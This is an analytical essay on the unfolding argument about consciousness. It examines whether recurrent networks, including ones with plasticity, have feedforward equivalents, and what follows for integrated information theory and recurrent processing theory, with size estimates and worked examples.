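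In the elimination method, each input either shuffles a stage's values or resets the stage to one particular value. Krohn and Rhodes showed how to break such stages down further, which sometimes makes the network even larger, and where this has to stop. The resetting can be done by single bits that an input can set to 0, set to 1 or leave alone. The shuffling can be done by machines whose shuffles form a simple group, which does not break down into smaller groups, much as a prime number has no smaller factors. A counter with a prime number of states is one example. The smallest example that isn't a counter consists of the 60 shuffles of five objects that take an even number of swaps.

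The three-state counter is a problem for Hanson and Walker's claim that the theorem gives every system with a φ above zero a feedforward equivalent with a φ of zero. In a one-way network where each unit stores one bit and the only input is the clock, the first unit depends only on itself, so it eventually repeats every one or two ticks. The second unit depends on itself and the first, so its period is the same as the first unit's or twice as long. Each later unit likewise either keeps or doubles the period of the units before it, so every period is a power of two. A counter that flashes a lamp every third tick has a period of three, so no network of this kind can run it forever, however many bits it has.

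For a machine with no redundant states, the theorem implies that one-bit parts are enough exactly when every cycle that a repeated sequence of inputs can produce has a length that is a power of two (including 1). People can easily do tasks that break this condition, such as pressing a button at every third tone.

There are ways around the problem, but each has a drawback. A unit with three possible values could step through them in turn, if the theory in question accepts it as a single unit. Two bits that feed each other could do the same, but they form a loop between units. If the other connections ran one way, the whole network would still have a φ of zero, but integrated information theory also applies to every subset of units, and the pair might have a nonzero φ.

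The remaining option is to accept a time limit. A one-way binary counter with 40 bits can count over a trillion tones, and loop-free logic can check whether the count is divisible by three. At one tone per second, this network would press the button correctly for more than 34,000 years. Doubling that time takes only one more bit and a little more logic, so the limit is a very minor drawback for this task.

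Experiments that interfere with the network also make relabelling harder. Doerig and colleagues count electrodes as inputs, so the replacement must respond correctly to them. Suppose an electrode forces a to 1 in place of a tick. The looped counter then jumps to 3 if it was at 0, but stays at 2 if it was already there. The even counts no longer move together, and the ticks allow no other division into pairs, so no one-way network with two bits can match the counter once the electrode is included. A larger network of one-bit parts still can, because forcing a to 1 leaves only two possible states and so adds no cycle longer than two.

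### Whether a stored value is a loop

In the one-way counter, each bit's next value depends on its current value, so each bit forms a loop with itself. A feedforward network can't contain loops. The counter is therefore recurrent, although Hanson and Walker call it strictly feedforward.

Hanson and Walker's smallest example starts with an AND gate and an OR gate that each read both gates' outputs. In the one-way replacement, the first bit only copies itself forever. If that counts as feedforward, so does the latch. The latch would then need no unfolding, and it would no longer matter that no network with a fixed window can match it.

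These networks therefore don't support P2, the premise that every recurrent system has feedforward equivalents, if "feedforward" keeps its ordinary meaning. But the unfolding argument needs only a system that behaves like a conscious one and is unconscious according to the theory under discussion. Whether a network whose parts feed back only to themselves meets that second condition depends on the theory.

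### Integrated information theory

The construction works best against the 2014 version of the theory. Oizumi and colleagues require every part of a conscious system both to affect the rest and to be affected by it. The high bit never affects the low bit, so the two don't form a whole and their φ is zero. Oizumi and colleagues also exclude each bit on its own, by definition, because a single element can't be divided into parts. On this version, the one-way counter is completely unconscious, while a looped circuit of the same size that behaves identically can have a φ above zero.

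The later versions still require influence in both directions. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2023) tests for it by cutting connections in one direction at a time. The one-way counter has no connections from high to low, so cutting in that direction changes nothing, and φ for the pair is again zero. But unlike the earlier versions, these allow a single unit to form a conscious system on its own.

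Albantakis and colleagues illustrate this with three coin counters, each with three bits and eight states. The counters give the same outputs and step through the same cycle. The paper calculates φ, which now measures how far a set of units forms one whole, and Φ, a sum over the causes and effects within that whole, which they take as the amount of consciousness. Two of the counters each form a single whole, with Φ values of 21.01 and 3.64. In the third, connections between units run only one way. Its φ as a whole is zero, and it splits into three separate one-bit systems with little Φ.

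Under the 2023 theory, then, the one-way counter isn't wholly unconscious, but has three tiny experiences instead of one larger one. This weakens the claim that the counter is a zombie but hardly helps the theory with the dilemma, because its predictions about consciousness still differ between systems that behave the same. Under the theory, a one-way machine that talked like a person would contain many minimal experiences but no one who has the experience the machine reports. The theory's defenders accept this kind of result. Albantakis and Tononi had already argued in *Causal Composition* (2019) that systems with equivalent overall dynamics can differ in how their parts act on one another.

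A recent revision changes the verdict on these particular examples. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026), in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, require a system to leave itself alternatives as well as to favour one of them. For a single unit that keeps its value with probability p, where p is above ½, φ is the smaller of two numbers:

p log₂(2p) and −log₂ p

When p = 1, the first quantity is 1 and the second is 0, so a unit that copies itself perfectly has a φ of zero. By these formulas, φ peaks at about 0.43, when p is about 0.74. The same requirement applies to larger systems, so a counter that never makes a mistake has a φ of zero with or without loops between its bits. As a result, the two four-state counters no longer differ in φ.

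The difference returns if each bit occasionally takes the wrong value. The looped pair then has a φ above zero, while the one-way pair's φ is still zero, though its single bits can now have a φ above zero. Mayner and colleagues add that alternatives can also appear when one describes a system in larger units, even if its smallest parts are nearly deterministic.

The choice of units also matters for the tollbooth. Hanson and Walker treat each flip-flop as one unit, but engineers commonly make flip-flops from logic gates that feed each other. Albantakis and colleagues say the analysis should ideally start from the smallest units that one can observe and manipulate. At the level of gates, even the one-way tollbooth contains loops between units, so its φ of zero at the level of flip-flops doesn't establish what the theory implies about the physical device.

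### Recurrent processing theory

Recurrent processing theory, on which consciousness begins when signals return from higher visual areas to lower ones, has no rule for a unit that stores its own value. In a one-way network, no signal returns from a later stage to an earlier one. If the theory requires such returning signals, the network lacks them however long its units store their values. The construction then counts against the theory for every machine that has a one-way form.

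A defender could instead say that a neuron that keeps itself active is already a small case of recurrent processing. The one-way counter would then have the feature that matters and would pose no problem for the theory. But the latch would have that feature too, so the defender would have to accept that a latch is conscious or say what else consciousness requires. The reading that requires an exchange between stages fits the theory's evidence better, since the recordings behind it concern signals that come back from other areas. If even one neuron that keeps itself active counts as recurrent, the only suitable counterpart is a network that stores nothing, and the limits on its window and size apply in full.

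## How large the feedforward network has to be

A feedforward network whose units store nothing generally has to be larger for a longer horizon, and how much larger depends on the construction. To compute running parity over 1,000 steps, unrolling needs 1,000 copies of a network with a handful of units, while a lookup table needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows, a number with 302 digits. Both are feedforward counterparts of the same recurrent network. Since P2 requires only one counterpart, an objection from size succeeds only if every construction is too large.

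### Unrolling

Unrolling a network of N units over T steps gives T layers of N units each, or N × T units in all. The number of connections also grows in proportion to T.

Both networks perform N × T unit updates. The recurrent network updates each of its N units T times, and the unrolled network updates each of its N × T units once. The unrolled network needs more hardware, though. As van Bergen and Kriegeskorte point out, a recurrent network can reuse its physical connections in every cycle, while the unrolled network needs a separate copy of them for each cycle.

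This count assumes that the experimenter reads each output from a different layer, as with the three gates that replaced the latch. Reading all the outputs from one fixed layer takes only one more layer. The layers are numbered from 0 to T, and all of them start in the recurrent network's starting state and receive the current input at each step. Each layer after layer 0 applies the recurrent network's rule to that input and to the previous layer's activity one step earlier. After one step, every layer except layer 0 matches the recurrent network's state. After two steps, all but layers 0 and 1 do. After T steps, only layer T still matches, but it has matched at every step, so all the outputs can be read from it.

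In this arrangement, no part has to work faster than in the original, whereas Oizumi and colleagues had to assume faster parts for their example. It also removes two restrictions in the theorem of He and colleagues, since inputs can keep arriving and the output stays in one place. But it requires more computation, because all N × (T + 1) units now update at every step.

If the recurrent network has fading memory, a feedforward network with a fixed number of layers can run indefinitely, provided layer 0 stays at zero. Miller and Hardt's formula gives a window of 917 steps for λ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, so the feedforward network is 917 times as large as the original, however long it runs.

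### Tables and chunks

With k possible inputs at each step, a lookup table for T steps needs kᵀ rows, so every further step multiplies its size by k. Extra input lines also multiply its size. If the input consists of a million nerve fibres (roughly the number in one optic nerve), each of which either fires or stays silent, the table for a single step needs 2 to the power of a million rows, a number with about 301,000 digits. An unrolled network only needs connections from the million fibres to each layer.

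Some designs fall between these extremes. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) ask how few layers a non-recurrent network needs to imitate a finite-state machine. They remark that a network can memorise the answers to all possible input sequences in a fixed number of layers, but only if it is exceptionally wide. A network can also work in chunks, with each layer using a smaller table to cover several steps. If each of √T layers covers √T steps, and the design doesn't exploit anything particular about the machine, the width grows as k to the power √T.

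The sizes below are for 1,000 steps with one on/off input. The row counts are for one starting state per chunk, so a machine with two states, such as the one that computes parity, needs twice as many rows.

| Steps per layer | Layers | Rows per layer | Rows in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | 102,400 |
| 50 | 20 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| 100 | 10 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10³¹ |
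| 1,000 | 1 | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ |

The full table is so large because it gives every input history its own rows, even when the differences between histories no longer matter. After 999 inputs, a parity machine is in one of only two states, and all histories that lead to the same state give the same outputs for the same later inputs. Unrolling avoids this duplication by passing the current state from step to step.

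### A single hidden layer

The universal approximation theorem sets no limit on how many units the single hidden layer may need, and some functions require an enormous number.

One example is a recurrent network whose state is a number h between 0 and 1. At each step, the network replaces h with 2h if h is at most ½ and with 2 − 2h otherwise, which two ReLU units can compute. After one step, the graph of the current state against the starting state rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. After two steps it does this twice, and after T steps it consists of 2ᵀ straight segments, each spanning the full range from 0 to 1.

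Unrolling this network takes 2T units. In a network with a single hidden layer, each ReLU unit can add at most one bend to the graph, so an exact copy needs at least 2ᵀ − 1 of them. The same minimum applies to any approximation with error below ½. The correct values alternate between 0 and 1 at the 2ᵀ + 1 points where the stretches begin and end, so the approximation must alternate between below and above ½, which takes just as many stretches. For 20 steps, the unrolled network has 40 units and the single-layer one has at least 1,048,575.

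This example requires great precision, because starting states less than a millionth apart can lead to opposite results after 20 steps. Noise in a brain would obscure differences that small.

Exponential growth can also occur with binary inputs. Suppose every hidden unit is an AND gate that turns on only when certain inputs are 1 and certain others are 0, and the output unit is an OR gate. To compute the parity of T inputs, every AND gate has to depend on every input. If a gate didn't depend on one of them, flipping that input would change the parity but leave the gate on, and the output would be wrong in one of the two cases. Each gate can therefore turn on for only one input sequence. Half of all sequences have an odd number of 1s, so the network needs 2ᵀ⁻¹ AND gates, or 524,288 for 20 inputs.

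If the hidden units can count how many inputs are 1, the same task takes only T of them. The first switches on if at least one input is 1, the second if at least two are, and so on, and their weights to the output alternate between +1 and −1. If three inputs are 1, the first three units are on and the output is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If four are 1, the output is 0. The exponential growth came from restricting both the number of layers and the kind of unit. P2 restricts neither, so these examples don't count against it, though they do count against relying on single-layer networks.

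### Fewer layers for finite-state machines

An unrolled network has one layer for each step. A network that simulates a finite-state machine can use far fewer layers, because it can process many steps in parallel.

The method treats each input as a rule that assigns a next state to every present state. For the latch, an input of 0 means "keep the current state" and an input of 1 means "switch on". Two successive rules can be combined into one, so "switch on" followed by "keep the current state" becomes "switch on". With eight inputs, the first layer combines neighbouring rules into four, the second combines those into two, and the third produces a single rule for the whole sequence. Applying this rule to the starting state gives the final state. Each layer halves the number of rules, so ten layers are enough for 1,000 inputs.

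To get the output at every step, each position first combines its rule with the one before it, then with the result from two positions back, then from four back, and so on. After ten rounds, every position has the combined rule for all inputs up to that point. This takes about 9,000 combinations, compared with 1,000 single steps in a chain.

Liu and colleagues prove that a Transformer, the non-recurrent architecture behind most language models, can imitate any finite-state machine in this way. The number of layers grows with the logarithm of T, and the width grows at most with the square of the number of states.

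The total size can also be modest. In *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages*, Göller and Manuel (2026) study loop-free circuits of AND and OR gates, each with any number of inputs, that answer a yes/no question about a whole input sequence. They note that if a finite-state machine can answer the question, a circuit whose size is proportional to the length of the sequence is always enough. They prove that, for each such question, the number of gates in the smallest circuit either stays fixed, grows roughly with the logarithm of the length, or grows in proportion to the length.

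The latch's final output belongs to the first class, because a single OR gate that reads all the inputs computes it. Checking whether at least two inputs were 1 belongs to the second, and parity belongs to the third. With 1,000 inputs, the positions from 0 to 999 can each be written as a ten-digit binary number. For each digit, one OR gate reads the inputs at positions where that digit is 0, and another reads those where it is 1. Any two positions differ in at least one digit, so at least two inputs were 1 exactly when both OR gates are on for some digit. Ten AND gates and a final OR gate check this, which brings the total to 31 gates. Unrolling a two-unit network over the same sequence would take 2,000 units.

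For some machines, even the number of layers can stay fixed as the sequence gets longer. Liu and colleagues show that one Transformer layer is enough for parity, because it can sum all the inputs at once and then check whether the total is odd. Two layers can track a walker who moves left or right along a corridor with a wall at each end, however long the corridor is. More generally, a fixed number of layers is enough for every machine that the Krohn-Rhodes theorem breaks down into counters and resettable memories. But their general proof uses a width that grows at least exponentially with the number of states.

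The standard hard case is keeping track of five objects while someone shuffles them. Liu and colleagues prove that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers, limited numerical precision and a width that grows no faster than a power of T can't do this for long sequences, unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal. TC⁰ contains the problems solvable by circuits of threshold gates that have a fixed number of layers and whose gate count grows no faster than a power of the input length. NC¹ has the same limit on gate count, but each gate takes only a few inputs and the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input length.

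Theorists expect the two classes to differ but had not proved it by early November 2026, when Göller and Manuel discussed a separation as a hypothetical result. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), which examines what Transformers can do without writing out intermediate steps, likewise assumes that the five-object problem is too hard for circuits with a fixed number of layers. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP later in November concerns circuits that add and multiply. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, explains that such circuits could be much weaker than ordinary logic circuits, so the proof doesn't separate the traditional complexity classes. Whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ doesn't affect P2, which allows any number of layers.

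Combining rules is of little use for imitating a brain, partly because there are too many states. The rule for an input has to list a next state for every present state, and even a network of 100 on/off units can have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, states. Unrolling such a network adds just 100 units per step, because the unrolled network computes the next state only for the state that actually occurs.

The other is that in an experiment the inputs arrive one at a time. By the time the last input arrives, an unrolled network has already processed the earlier ones and has only one layer left to compute. A network with few layers is faster when the whole sequence is available from the start, as with a written text, but in an experiment it still can't answer until the last input arrives.

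### The number of units for a brain

The usual estimate for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. If one unit stands in for each neuron and each step lasts one millisecond, unrolling needs 86 billion units for every millisecond of the horizon. The table below compares this with the size of a lookup table for a single input line that is on or off in each millisecond.

| Horizon | Steps | Units in the unrolled network | Rows in the lookup table |
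|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds | 300 | 2.6 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
| 1 second | 1,000 | 8.6 × 10¹³ | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ |
| 1 hour | 3.6 million | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ | a number with 1.08 million digits |
| 80 years | 2.5 trillion | 2.2 × 10²³ | a number with 760 billion digits |

The network unrolled for 0.3 seconds has as many units as 300 brains have neurons, and the one unrolled for 80 years has about as many as there are molecules in 6.5 grams of water. The lookup table covers only one input line, but after 266 milliseconds it has more rows than the observable universe has atoms (about 10⁸⁰).

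These figures bear on a claim in *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* (2022), in which the neuroscientist Adam Safron defends a theory on which consciousness probably requires recurrent processing. He grants that recurrence may not be strictly necessary for the functions associated with consciousness, but suggests that it may be necessary in practice. He writes that unrolling a network the size of a human brain may take "supra-astronomical resources" even for the hundreds of milliseconds that brain-wide broadcasting of information takes, and that a feedforward device for a single conscious state might not fit within the observable universe.

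For unrolling, the first claim is wrong by a wide margin. The 2.6 × 10¹³ units needed for 0.3 seconds are at most a few hundred times the number of stars in the Milky Way. More realistic assumptions only multiply this number. If imitating one neuron took a thousand units and the steps were ten times shorter, 0.3 seconds would need 2.6 × 10¹⁷ units. To reach the number of atoms in the observable universe at one-millisecond steps, each neuron would need about 4 × 10⁶⁶ units.

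Counting connections doesn't change the conclusion either. If each neuron has 5,000 connections, the network unrolled over 0.3 seconds has about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ of them. Signals that take several milliseconds to travel between neurons require no additional units, because their connections can skip the layers in between.

Safron gives no calculation for his claim. It would be true of a lookup table, which needs 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows to cover just 0.3 seconds of input on a single line. It could also be true of a network with one hidden layer, if the brain's input-output function is as hard for such a network to represent as the zigzag in the earlier example. But his claim is about unrolling, which makes the network grow only linearly with the number of time steps. His more modest point, that brains may need recurrence for practical reasons, still holds, because 300 brains' worth of neurons wouldn't fit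 in a skull.

A network that replaces only part of the brain, such as the sound-processing areas in Doerig and colleagues' implant example, needs even fewer units. Suppose these areas contain 100 million neurons and their activity fades so quickly that inputs older than 0.3 seconds hardly matter. An implant with a window of 300 steps then needs 30 billion units, about a third of the number of neurons in a whole brain, and can run for the rest of the patient's life. If some of the activity lasted ten seconds, the implant would need a trillion units.

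### Block's table-driven machine

The idea that a feedforward or memorised counterpart of a mind must be impossibly large probably owes much to a 1981 thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block. Block imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for up to an hour because its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length. Whenever the other person types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and replies with the next line. Block argued that such a machine could converse as well as a person and still have no intelligence of its own.

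To estimate its size roughly, suppose the person types 3,000 characters in the hour on a keyboard with 30 symbols. There are 30³⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, a number with more than 4,400 digits. Leaving out nonsense makes the list much shorter, but its length still grows exponentially with the number of characters typed. If on average only two symbols could sensibly come next, there would still be 2³⁰⁰⁰ inputs, or about 10⁹⁰³.

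Suppose a recurrent network with a million units could hold the same conversation, taking one step for each character it reads. Unrolling it over the 3,000 characters the person types would take three billion units, or 300 billion if the network needed a hundred steps per character. Nobody knows how many units good conversation requires, but unrolling multiplies that number by the number of steps, whereas the size of Block's list depends on the number of possible conversations.

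The size estimates that Stuart Shieber and Drew McDermott later made for table-driven machines therefore apply only to tables. They would rule out an unrolled network only if every loop-free device with the same behaviour had to be as large as the table, and the unrolled network is smaller.

Block's conclusion that his machine isn't intelligent doesn't apply to unrolled networks either. His machine retrieves an answer that someone else worked out in advance, whereas an unrolled network computes its answer when the question arrives and goes through the same intermediate states as the recurrent network. Someone who denies that a lookup table has a mind because it computes nothing needs a different reason to deny that an unrolled network has one. Integrated information theory provides a reason, because φ is zero for any feedforward system, whether or not it computes. But the intuition that a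 mere table can't be conscious supports only the theory's conclusion about tables, not its conclusion about unrolled networks.

### What recurrence saves in practice

Unrolling shows how large a feedforward counterpart may need to be, but it reveals little about how much larger feedforward networks are when engineers design them for a task. An engineer can drop units that make no difference, give each layer different weights, or use an entirely different method. Doerig and colleagues accept that feedforward counterparts are generally larger, but name image recognition as an exception. They think the brain has loops because it has to fit inside a skull.

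Experiments on image recognition suggest that loops save hardware more than computation. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe a recurrent network by Spoerer and colleagues that computes a probability for every possible label after each step and stops once these probabilities are concentrated enough. Harder images take more steps. Spoerer and colleagues could trade accuracy for speed by changing the threshold.

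They compared this network with three feedforward networks of similar design that required different amounts of computation. For each feedforward network, they set the recurrent network's threshold so that both performed the same number of arithmetic operations per image on average, and the two were about equally accurate. Recurrence therefore brought little or no gain in accuracy for the same amount of computation. Its advantage was that one network could replace all three and use more computation on the images that required it. This is consistent with unrolling, in which both networks perform the same number of updates and only the amount of hardware differs.

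Loops can also reduce the number of different weights. ResNets, which are deep feedforward networks with connections that skip some layers, become equivalent to unrolled recurrent networks if certain layers have identical weights. According to van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, Liao and Poggio trained ResNets with this constraint and found that they did about as well on standard image tests as unconstrained ResNets, with far fewer weights to adjust. The constrained networks still had to perform every layer's computation, but a machine could store the shared weights once and reuse them.

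How much a task gains from recurrence depends on whether repeating the same operation is useful for it. van Bergen and Kriegeskorte note that a deep feedforward network can't always be compressed into a recurrent one, because its layers may do different things. They call a network realistic if it fits within the limits of the brain or computer that has to run it. Some realistic recurrent networks remain realistic when unrolled into feedforward ones, while others become too deep or have too many connections. van Bergen and Kriegeskorte suggest that the second group is especially interesting, because a feedforward network can't replace these recurrent networks in practice.

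Training can also produce networks with far fewer layers than steps. When Liu and colleagues trained shallow Transformers to imitate a wide variety of finite-state machines, the Transformers usually found such solutions. But these solutions did poorly on sequences of lengths that hadn't occurred in training, and recurrent networks did better when the training data gave only limited information about the correct states. A recurrent network that has learned the right rule for one step can apply it at every later step, while a shallow feedforward network has to learn a method for the whole sequence.

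Liu and colleagues were able to fix this by training Transformers to output intermediate states and to attend mostly to recent ones. The Transformers then learned to process the sequence step by step, much as a recurrent network does. But feeding a Transformer's output back in as input creates a loop, so this fix gives up the feedforward design.

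## Whether a network with fixed weights can match one that learns

An unrolled network has the same weights in every layer because the recurrent network it copies has the same weights at every step. But a brain's own activity strengthens and weakens its connections while it runs, which is called plasticity. Someone who answers a question wrongly and then hears the right answer may get it right a minute later, while a copy built only from the weights the brain had at the start might repeat the mistake.

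### The case from plasticity

In *A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument*, a November 2025 preprint that Neuroscience of Consciousness published in June 2026, O'Reilly-Shah, Selvitella and Schurger argue that rapid plasticity destroys the equivalence the unfolding argument relies on. They conclude that a plastic recurrent network has features that no static feedforward network (one whose weights stay as the designer set them) can capture. Their proofs concern the weights' dependence on history, the network's dynamics, information theory, stability under perturbation, growing complexity and limited resources. Schurger also co-wrote the original unfolding argument with three others.

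The three don't claim that consciousness requires plasticity. In the preprint, they say their limits on the argument apply if consciousness arises from neural processes that extend over time. In the journal version, they add that they haven't shown recurrence, plasticity or process to be necessary, only that the unfolding argument doesn't rule out experiments on whether these matter.

O'Reilly-Shah's *Computational Dynamic Monism* (2026) identifies consciousness with a process in plastic recurrent networks, in which feedback combines present signals with delayed traces of earlier ones. His blog post *Do Or Do Not. There Is No Be* states that the unfolding argument doesn't apply to biological brains at all.

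How much the proofs establish depends on how long the two networks must stay equivalent. The preprint's abstract doesn't mention a time span. According to Closer to Truth's *O'Reilly-Shah's State Space Theory and Computational Dynamic Monism*, a summary that O'Reilly-Shah checked in March 2026, no static feedforward network can stay equivalent to a plastic recurrent one "over unbounded time", because the plastic network keeps modifying itself in ways that a fixed architecture can't track. If that is the theorem, it leaves open whether a static network can match a plastic one for an hour or a lifetime.

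How rapidly the weights change also matters. If a trial lasts half a second and the weights hardly change in that time, a copy with frozen weights will match the network that learns. The objection therefore works only if the weights change on the timescale of perception, or if experiments last long enough for slower learning to show.

### One weight over three steps

The smallest possible learner has a single connection with weight w. It receives a number x and gives the output wx. A teacher then supplies the number it should have given, the target, and the weight changes by the rule

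w' = w + 0.5(target − wx)x

When x is 1, this correction closes half the gap between the output and the target. If x and the target are both 1 at every step and the weight w starts at 0, it becomes 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. Since the learner produces each output before correcting the weight, its first four outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875.

The usual unrolling fails here because every layer copies the starting weight, so every output is 0. Giving each layer its own fixed weight (0, then 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875) reproduces this run but fails if the targets change. If the second target is 0, for example, the weight should fall from 0.5 to 0.25 instead of rising to 0.75. The unrolled copy therefore has to compute the weight from the run so far and carry it as a signal.

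In such a copy, each layer receives the current value of w from the layer before, together with x and the target for its own step, then computes w' and passes it on. The numbers 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 now appear as activity in successive layers, while the connections between the layers never change. The outputs below are all for x = 1.

| System | Outputs for targets 1, 1, 1 | Outputs for targets 1, 0, 1 |
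|---|---|---|
| The learner | 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 | 0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.625 |
| Copy with the starting weight in every layer | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Copy with a different fixed weight in each layer | 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 | 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 |
| Copy that carries the weight as activity | 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 | 0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.625 |

The same method works for a network of any size. Let the state s(t) consist of all the activities h(t) and all the weights W(t), and let the input x(t) include anything a teacher supplies. One rule F, which covers both the activity and the learning, then gives the next state:

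s(t+1) = F(s(t), x(t))

Substituting each line into the next removes the loops, as it did for a network with fixed weights, and works the same way whether a number in the state stands for an activity or a weight. The substitution is exact for every input sequence up to the chosen horizon. It covers any learning rule that depends only on the present state and input, however fast the weights change. If a rule also depends on earlier activity, as when a connection strengthens because one neuron fired shortly before another, the state needs a few more numbers to record that activity.

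Brains also grow new connections and neurons. The copy can include every connection that might form before the horizon, with a weight of 0 until it forms. New neurons can start as silent units. Many of these units may never do anything, but their number is finite because a brain can grow only so much in a limited time.

Plasticity therefore doesn't break the equivalence over a finite number of steps, at least for networks that run in discrete time, but the copy has to include the learning.

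Closer to Truth describes a static network as moving through a space of states while it computes, and a plastic network as moving through a space of functions, because the function a plastic network computes later may differ from the one it computes now. The one-weight learner does move through functions in this way, since it multiplies its input first by 0, then by 0.5 and so on.

But the latch also moves from one function to another, even though its weights never change. While it is off, it repeats its input, and once it is on, it outputs 1 whatever the input. Any system whose response depends on its state can be described as moving through functions, and a system whose weights change can be described as moving through states. Which description fits better may matter to a theory of consciousness, but it doesn't affect the outputs.

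A similar choice affects what O'Reilly-Shah's blog post presents as a difficulty for integrated information theory. The theory calculates φ from a table of how likely each state of a system is to follow each other state. Learning changes the table, so defenders have to recalculate φ as the brain changes. If the state includes the weights, one table covers the whole run. Whether the theory allows this depends on whether it counts connections as units. That doesn't affect whether the unrolled copy behaves like the original.

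### What the copy has to contain

An ordinary unit can multiply signals by fixed weights but not by each other. The copy has to compute wx, where both w and x are now signals, so it needs more than a single sum of ordinary units.

Some kinds of network contain units that multiply signals. The gates in an LSTM do it, and so does the attention mechanism in a Transformer. Networks without them can use the identity

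wx = ¼[(w + x)² − (w − x)²]

which leaves only squares to compute. Ordinary units can approximate a square as closely as one likes over a limited range. If weights and signals take only finitely many values, logic gates can do the multiplication exactly. For a weight and a signal that are each 0 or 1, a single AND gate is enough.

Whether errors from approximate multiplication build up from layer to layer depends on x. Suppose each layer miscalculates the new weight by at most ε. If x is 1, the rule halves the existing error before the next one is added, so the total never exceeds 2ε, however many layers there are. If x is 3, each step multiplies the existing error by 3.5, and after 20 steps the total can reach about 30 billion times ε. The learner itself is useless in that case, because its weight swings further from the correct value at every step. A designer who knows the number of steps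 can still make ε small enough, and logic gates avoid the problem.

Carrying the weights also makes the copy larger. With 86 billion neurons and 5,000 connections each, a brain has 4.3 × 10¹⁴ weights. If each weight needs one unit per millisecond, the copy needs 1.3 × 10¹⁷ units to cover 0.3 seconds and 1.1 × 10²⁷ to cover 80 years, not counting the units that do the multiplication. That is about 5,000 times as many as a copy of a brain that didn't learn would need, but the number still grows only in proportion to time.

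The designer also needs to know more about the original, because the starting state now includes the strength of every connection at the moment the copy takes over. This is a single number for the one-weight learner, but for a person it includes whatever a lifetime of learning has left in the brain. A copy with the right wiring but the wrong starting weights would copy someone with a different past.

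### Networks that learn while their weights stay fixed

In 1990, long before the dispute over unfolding, Neil Cotter and Peter Conwell showed that recurrent networks with fixed weights can learn, because activity that persists in a loop can replace a changing weight. For the one-weight learner, this means replacing w with a unit that sends its value back to itself and adds the correction at each step.

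Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) trained networks to learn in this way instead of designing the learning rule by hand. They trained LSTMs on many functions, giving the network at each step an input and the correct answer to the previous one. Then they froze the weights. The frozen network could still learn a new function from a series of examples, storing everything it learned in its activity.

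These networks show that learning doesn't require changing weights, but they still have loops. Unrolling removes the loops. An LSTM with frozen weights is an ordinary recurrent network, so anyone who accepts that unrolling works for ordinary recurrent networks up to a horizon has to accept that it works for this one. The unrolled version is static and feedforward, and it learns from examples.

Transformers do something similar without unrolling. A language model with frozen weights can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. In 2022, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that a simplified attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, on examples it receives as input.

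Suppose the layer receives two examples, each consisting of an input and its correct output, and then a new input q. It multiplies each example's input by its output, adds the two products, and multiplies the sum by 0.2 and by q. The result is the same prediction that a weight starting at 0 would give after one step of gradient descent on the examples. If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the sum is 2 + 8 = 10, and the layer predicts 2q. If they are (1, 3) and (2, 6), the sum is 3 + 12 = 15, and the same layer predicts 3q. For q = 3, it predicts 6 in the first case and 9 in the second, although only its input has changed.

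Von Oswald and colleagues stacked such layers to carry out several steps, much as the unrolled learner does. Signals pass through a Transformer's layers in one direction while it reads a prompt, so reading is feedforward, although the model feeds its own words back in when it writes a long answer. The Transformer can use only the examples that fit in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. This limit is a horizon of the kind that every static feedforward network has.

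Changing an additive signal can also change what a network does, even if no signal multiplies another. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024) gives theoretical and numerical evidence that feedforward networks with fixed random weights can perform several different tasks if training adjusts only their biases, the constants that each unit adds to its sum. It extends the result to recurrent networks that predict how dynamical systems behave. A bias has the same effect as a constant signal from another unit, so an earlier layer could supply the biases and select the task. In these experiments, though, a training procedure outside the network set the biases, so the results show how much fixed weights can do but are weaker evidence that a network can learn on its own.

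### Whether plasticity makes a difference over unlimited time

Over unlimited time, the claim attributed to O'Reilly-Shah, Selvitella and Schurger is true of many learners, including the one-weight learner if x is sometimes 0. An input of 0 doesn't change the weight, because the correction includes a factor of x. If the learner gets one lesson with x and the target both 1, then k inputs of 0, and then an input of 1, it outputs 0.5. Without the lesson, it outputs 0. A static feedforward network whose input covers only the last k + 1 steps gives the same output in both cases, so it is off by at least 0.25 in one of them.

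The latch fails in the same way although its weights never change, so plasticity isn't necessary for the failure.

Nor is it sufficient. If x is 1 at every step, the learning rule simplifies to

w' = ½w + ½target

which is the leaky unit's rule with half the target as its input. With targets and a starting weight between 0 and 1, a static feedforward network with a window of eight lessons stays within 0.004 of this learner forever. If the rule closed the whole gap at each step instead of half, the new weight would simply equal the latest target, and a window of one lesson would match the learner exactly. In both versions the weight can change at every step, which is as rapid as plasticity gets in a system with discrete steps.

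Whether a network with fixed weights can match one that learns depends on how long the learning network keeps information that can affect its behaviour. Plasticity is one way to keep it, and in brains probably the most important. If learning can leave a permanent trace in the connections, no fixed window of past inputs is enough to match the network's behaviour over unlimited time, even if all its activity dies out within seconds.

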